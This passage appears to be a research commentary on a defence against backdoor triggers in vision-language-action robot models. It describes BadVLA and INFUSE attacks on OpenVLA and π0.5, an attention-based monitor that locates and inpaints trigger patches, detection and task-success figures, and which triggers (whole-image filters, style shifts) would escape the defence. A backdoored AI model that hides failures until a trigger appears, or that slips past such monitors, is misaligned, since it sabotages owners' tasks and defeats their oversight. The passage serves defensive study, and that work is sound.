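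They combine these into what they call a compact causal footprint, a small region of the image (at most 16 tokens, or about 6% of the grid) that gains attention in the late layers. Covering the region must also bring an anomaly score back into the range seen in clean runs. "Causal" here means only that covering the region causes the monitor's score to return to normal. The test doesn't identify the internal mechanism that misdirects the arm.

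Fu and colleagues do offer a mechanism. They suppose that the trigger activates a "shared shortcut direction", which adds the same amount of evidence to every token. Their uncertainty score for a token with evidence E is

V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the model's vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of 10 and three tokens with evidence 1, 4 and 9. Their scores are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.34. If a trigger adds 100 to each, the scores become 0.083, 0.081 and 0.078, and the differences between parts of the scene have almost vanished.

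A shared direction would therefore explain the uniform uncertainty, but Fu and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition and don't claim to have measured one. Anything else that raised the evidence everywhere would have the same effect. Their argument also concerns tokens within one image, while the directional account is about shifts in the same direction across inputs.

The compactness is also partly a result of the choice of triggers. They were patches and small objects, so covering a small region would be expected to help. Fu and colleagues exclude from the scope of their defence filters over the whole image and triggers that can't be separated from the objects in the task. A warp or a sunset style would probably not leave such a compact footprint.

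The defence works well against triggers that do fit the description. It flagged 1,989 of 2,000 simulated runs with a BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with an INFUSE trigger, and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. After finding the region, the defence fills it in to match the surroundings and passes the altered image to the robot model. OpenVLA with a BadVLA backdoor failed every triggered task without the defence and completed between 84.0% and 97.6% with it, depending on the group of tasks.

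Fu and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm running a backdoored π0.5, with 30 attempts at each of two tasks. With the trigger present, the arm succeeded only once on each task. The defence raised this to 15 successes on one task and 24 on the other. On the harder task, the backdoored model succeeded only 17 times even without the trigger, compared with 26 for a clean model, so an attentive owner might have noticed a problem.

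The repair removes the trigger by filling in part of the image, which would work just as well if the trigger shifted each input's features in a different direction. It therefore doesn't test the directional account, whereas FIRE does by subtracting the shift from the features.
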